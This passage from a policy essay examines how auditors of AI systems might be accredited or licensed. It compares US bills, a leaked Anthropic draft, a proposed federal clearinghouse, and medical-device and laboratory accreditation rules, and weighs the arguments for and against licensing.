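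The Senate may take a different approach. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on their own safety bill. Another Senate proposal, the VET AI Act, would set up a committee to recommend criteria for certifying people and organisations that assess AI, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Senator Introduces VET AI Act to Establish Independent Verification Framework*. BABL AI audits AI systems and trains auditors, so it has a commercial interest in such a scheme.

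The White House has a separate framework for testing frontier models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government won't disclose the evaluation criteria or name its trusted partners. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are qualified.

### Anthropic's draft and the clearinghouse

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, but they would not need a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers could pay evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent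 risk within 72 hours.

Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves as fit for the work, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. So the draft keeps the word "independent" but assigns nobody outside the evaluator to decide who is "qualified".

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and considers it inadequate. Cimino promised a rewrite of the parts that would override state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

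The Federation of American Scientists proposes nearly the opposite arrangement. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. The government would oversee the firms directly. The Federation thinks Congress needs to create the clearinghouse because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

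The clearinghouse would remove the developer's choice of auditor, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in place. But the fee would be optional, and a developer that wanted a lenient auditor would have little reason to join unless the law or its customers pushed it to. The accreditation standards would also matter a lot for an accuracy audit, because a clearinghouse that accredited firms only in AI testing could assign a paediatric chatbot to a firm without a paediatrician.

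### Where the law asks for subject expertise

EU medical-device law is older than the AI Act and much more specific about who may judge a product. A notified body for devices must have permanent staff with "relevant clinical expertise". These staff decide when to bring in an outside specialist and must be able to "scientifically challenge" the manufacturer's clinical data. Product reviewers need a relevant degree and several years' experience, including some with the kind of technology they are assessing.

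Under these rules, AI software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment usually needs a notified body's approval if its maker intends it for that purpose. The maker of a general chatbot can often avoid this requirement by saying the product isn't for medical use, even if doctors and patients use it that way. Clinicians at a notified body mainly review the maker's evidence, so they may never grade a fresh sample of answers themselves.

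US law requires the outside panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration on devices to include both clinical and engineering expertise, but the agency consults these panels on only some devices. Some software for doctors is exempt from device law if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. Tools that cite their sources, such as OpenEvidence, may qualify for that exemption.

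In law, the nearest equivalent to a standard for AI auditors applies to the lawyers who use the tool. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the American Bar Association expects lawyers to verify a tool's output as far as the task requires. A qualified person therefore checks individual answers before they reach a client, but nobody has to measure how often the tool is wrong.

Accreditation of scientific laboratories is a more promising model. Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body recognises a laboratory as competent to carry out particular tests, such as measuring lead in water, and lists those tests in the accreditation. The accreditation covers measurements, not an AI system's statements about science. None of the rules or proposals described here requires a historian to audit an AI system's accuracy in history.

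| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Expertise it asks for | Does it require expertise in the field of the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Law, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply | AI, data and the Act's requirements | Only in general words |
| EU scientific panel | Law | AI | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Testing models, and the risk in question | Only for systemic risks |
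| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary | AI and management systems | No, only familiarity with the client's sector |
| ISACA and IAPP certificates | Voluntary | Auditing or AI governance | No |
| New York City hiring law | Law | None stated | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Safety of frontier models | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Unofficial draft | Evaluators certify themselves | No |
| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Minimum standards for accreditation | Depends on those standards |
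| EU medical-device law | Law | Clinical and technical | Yes |

### Should auditors need a licence?

Supporters of licensing argue that the market won't reward strict auditors. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Customers would struggle to stop this because most can't judge the auditors themselves.

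Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That threat would matter a great deal, because the bill protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over such risks except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

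One argument against licensing is that there aren't enough qualified people. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, describes a substantial shortage of experts in responsible AI relative to demand. Requiring independence from the AI industry could worsen the shortage, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, warns that policymakers still have to build most of what such a regime would need, including the bodies that assess models.

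Licensing could also protect the first licensed firms from competition. A large consultancy can afford to prepare a long application and wait for approval, while a small group of clinicians and statisticians may not be able to. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would require a yearly report to Congress on barriers to entry and the number of licensed bodies.

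The third objection is that the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A licence might therefore certify an auditor's skill in using an unreliable test. But this is a better argument for rules that officials can update than for having no rules. The FRONTIER Act would let officials revoke a licence if an auditor's methods became obsolete, whereas Anthropic's draft would prevent them from setting standards even after the methods improved.

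The shortage matters less for accuracy audits in medicine and law, because there are many licensed doctors and lawyers. People who know how to test AI systems are scarcer, but one of them can work with graders from several fields. Accreditation could reasonably start as voluntary, so that small groups can still publish audits, and become compulsory only where a certificate gives the developer a legal benefit.

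Besides checking qualifications, an accreditation body would have to look at who selects the auditor and test the graders on answers with planted errors. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that qualifications alone would not be enough.

An accreditation scheme for AI auditors could list what each accreditation covers, as laboratory accreditation does. A firm might be accredited to audit answers about adult cardiology in the UK, for example, but not about children's heart disease or American prescribing rules. A hospital could then check whether the firm behind a vendor's accuracy figure had shown competence in the field where the hospital planned to use the tool.
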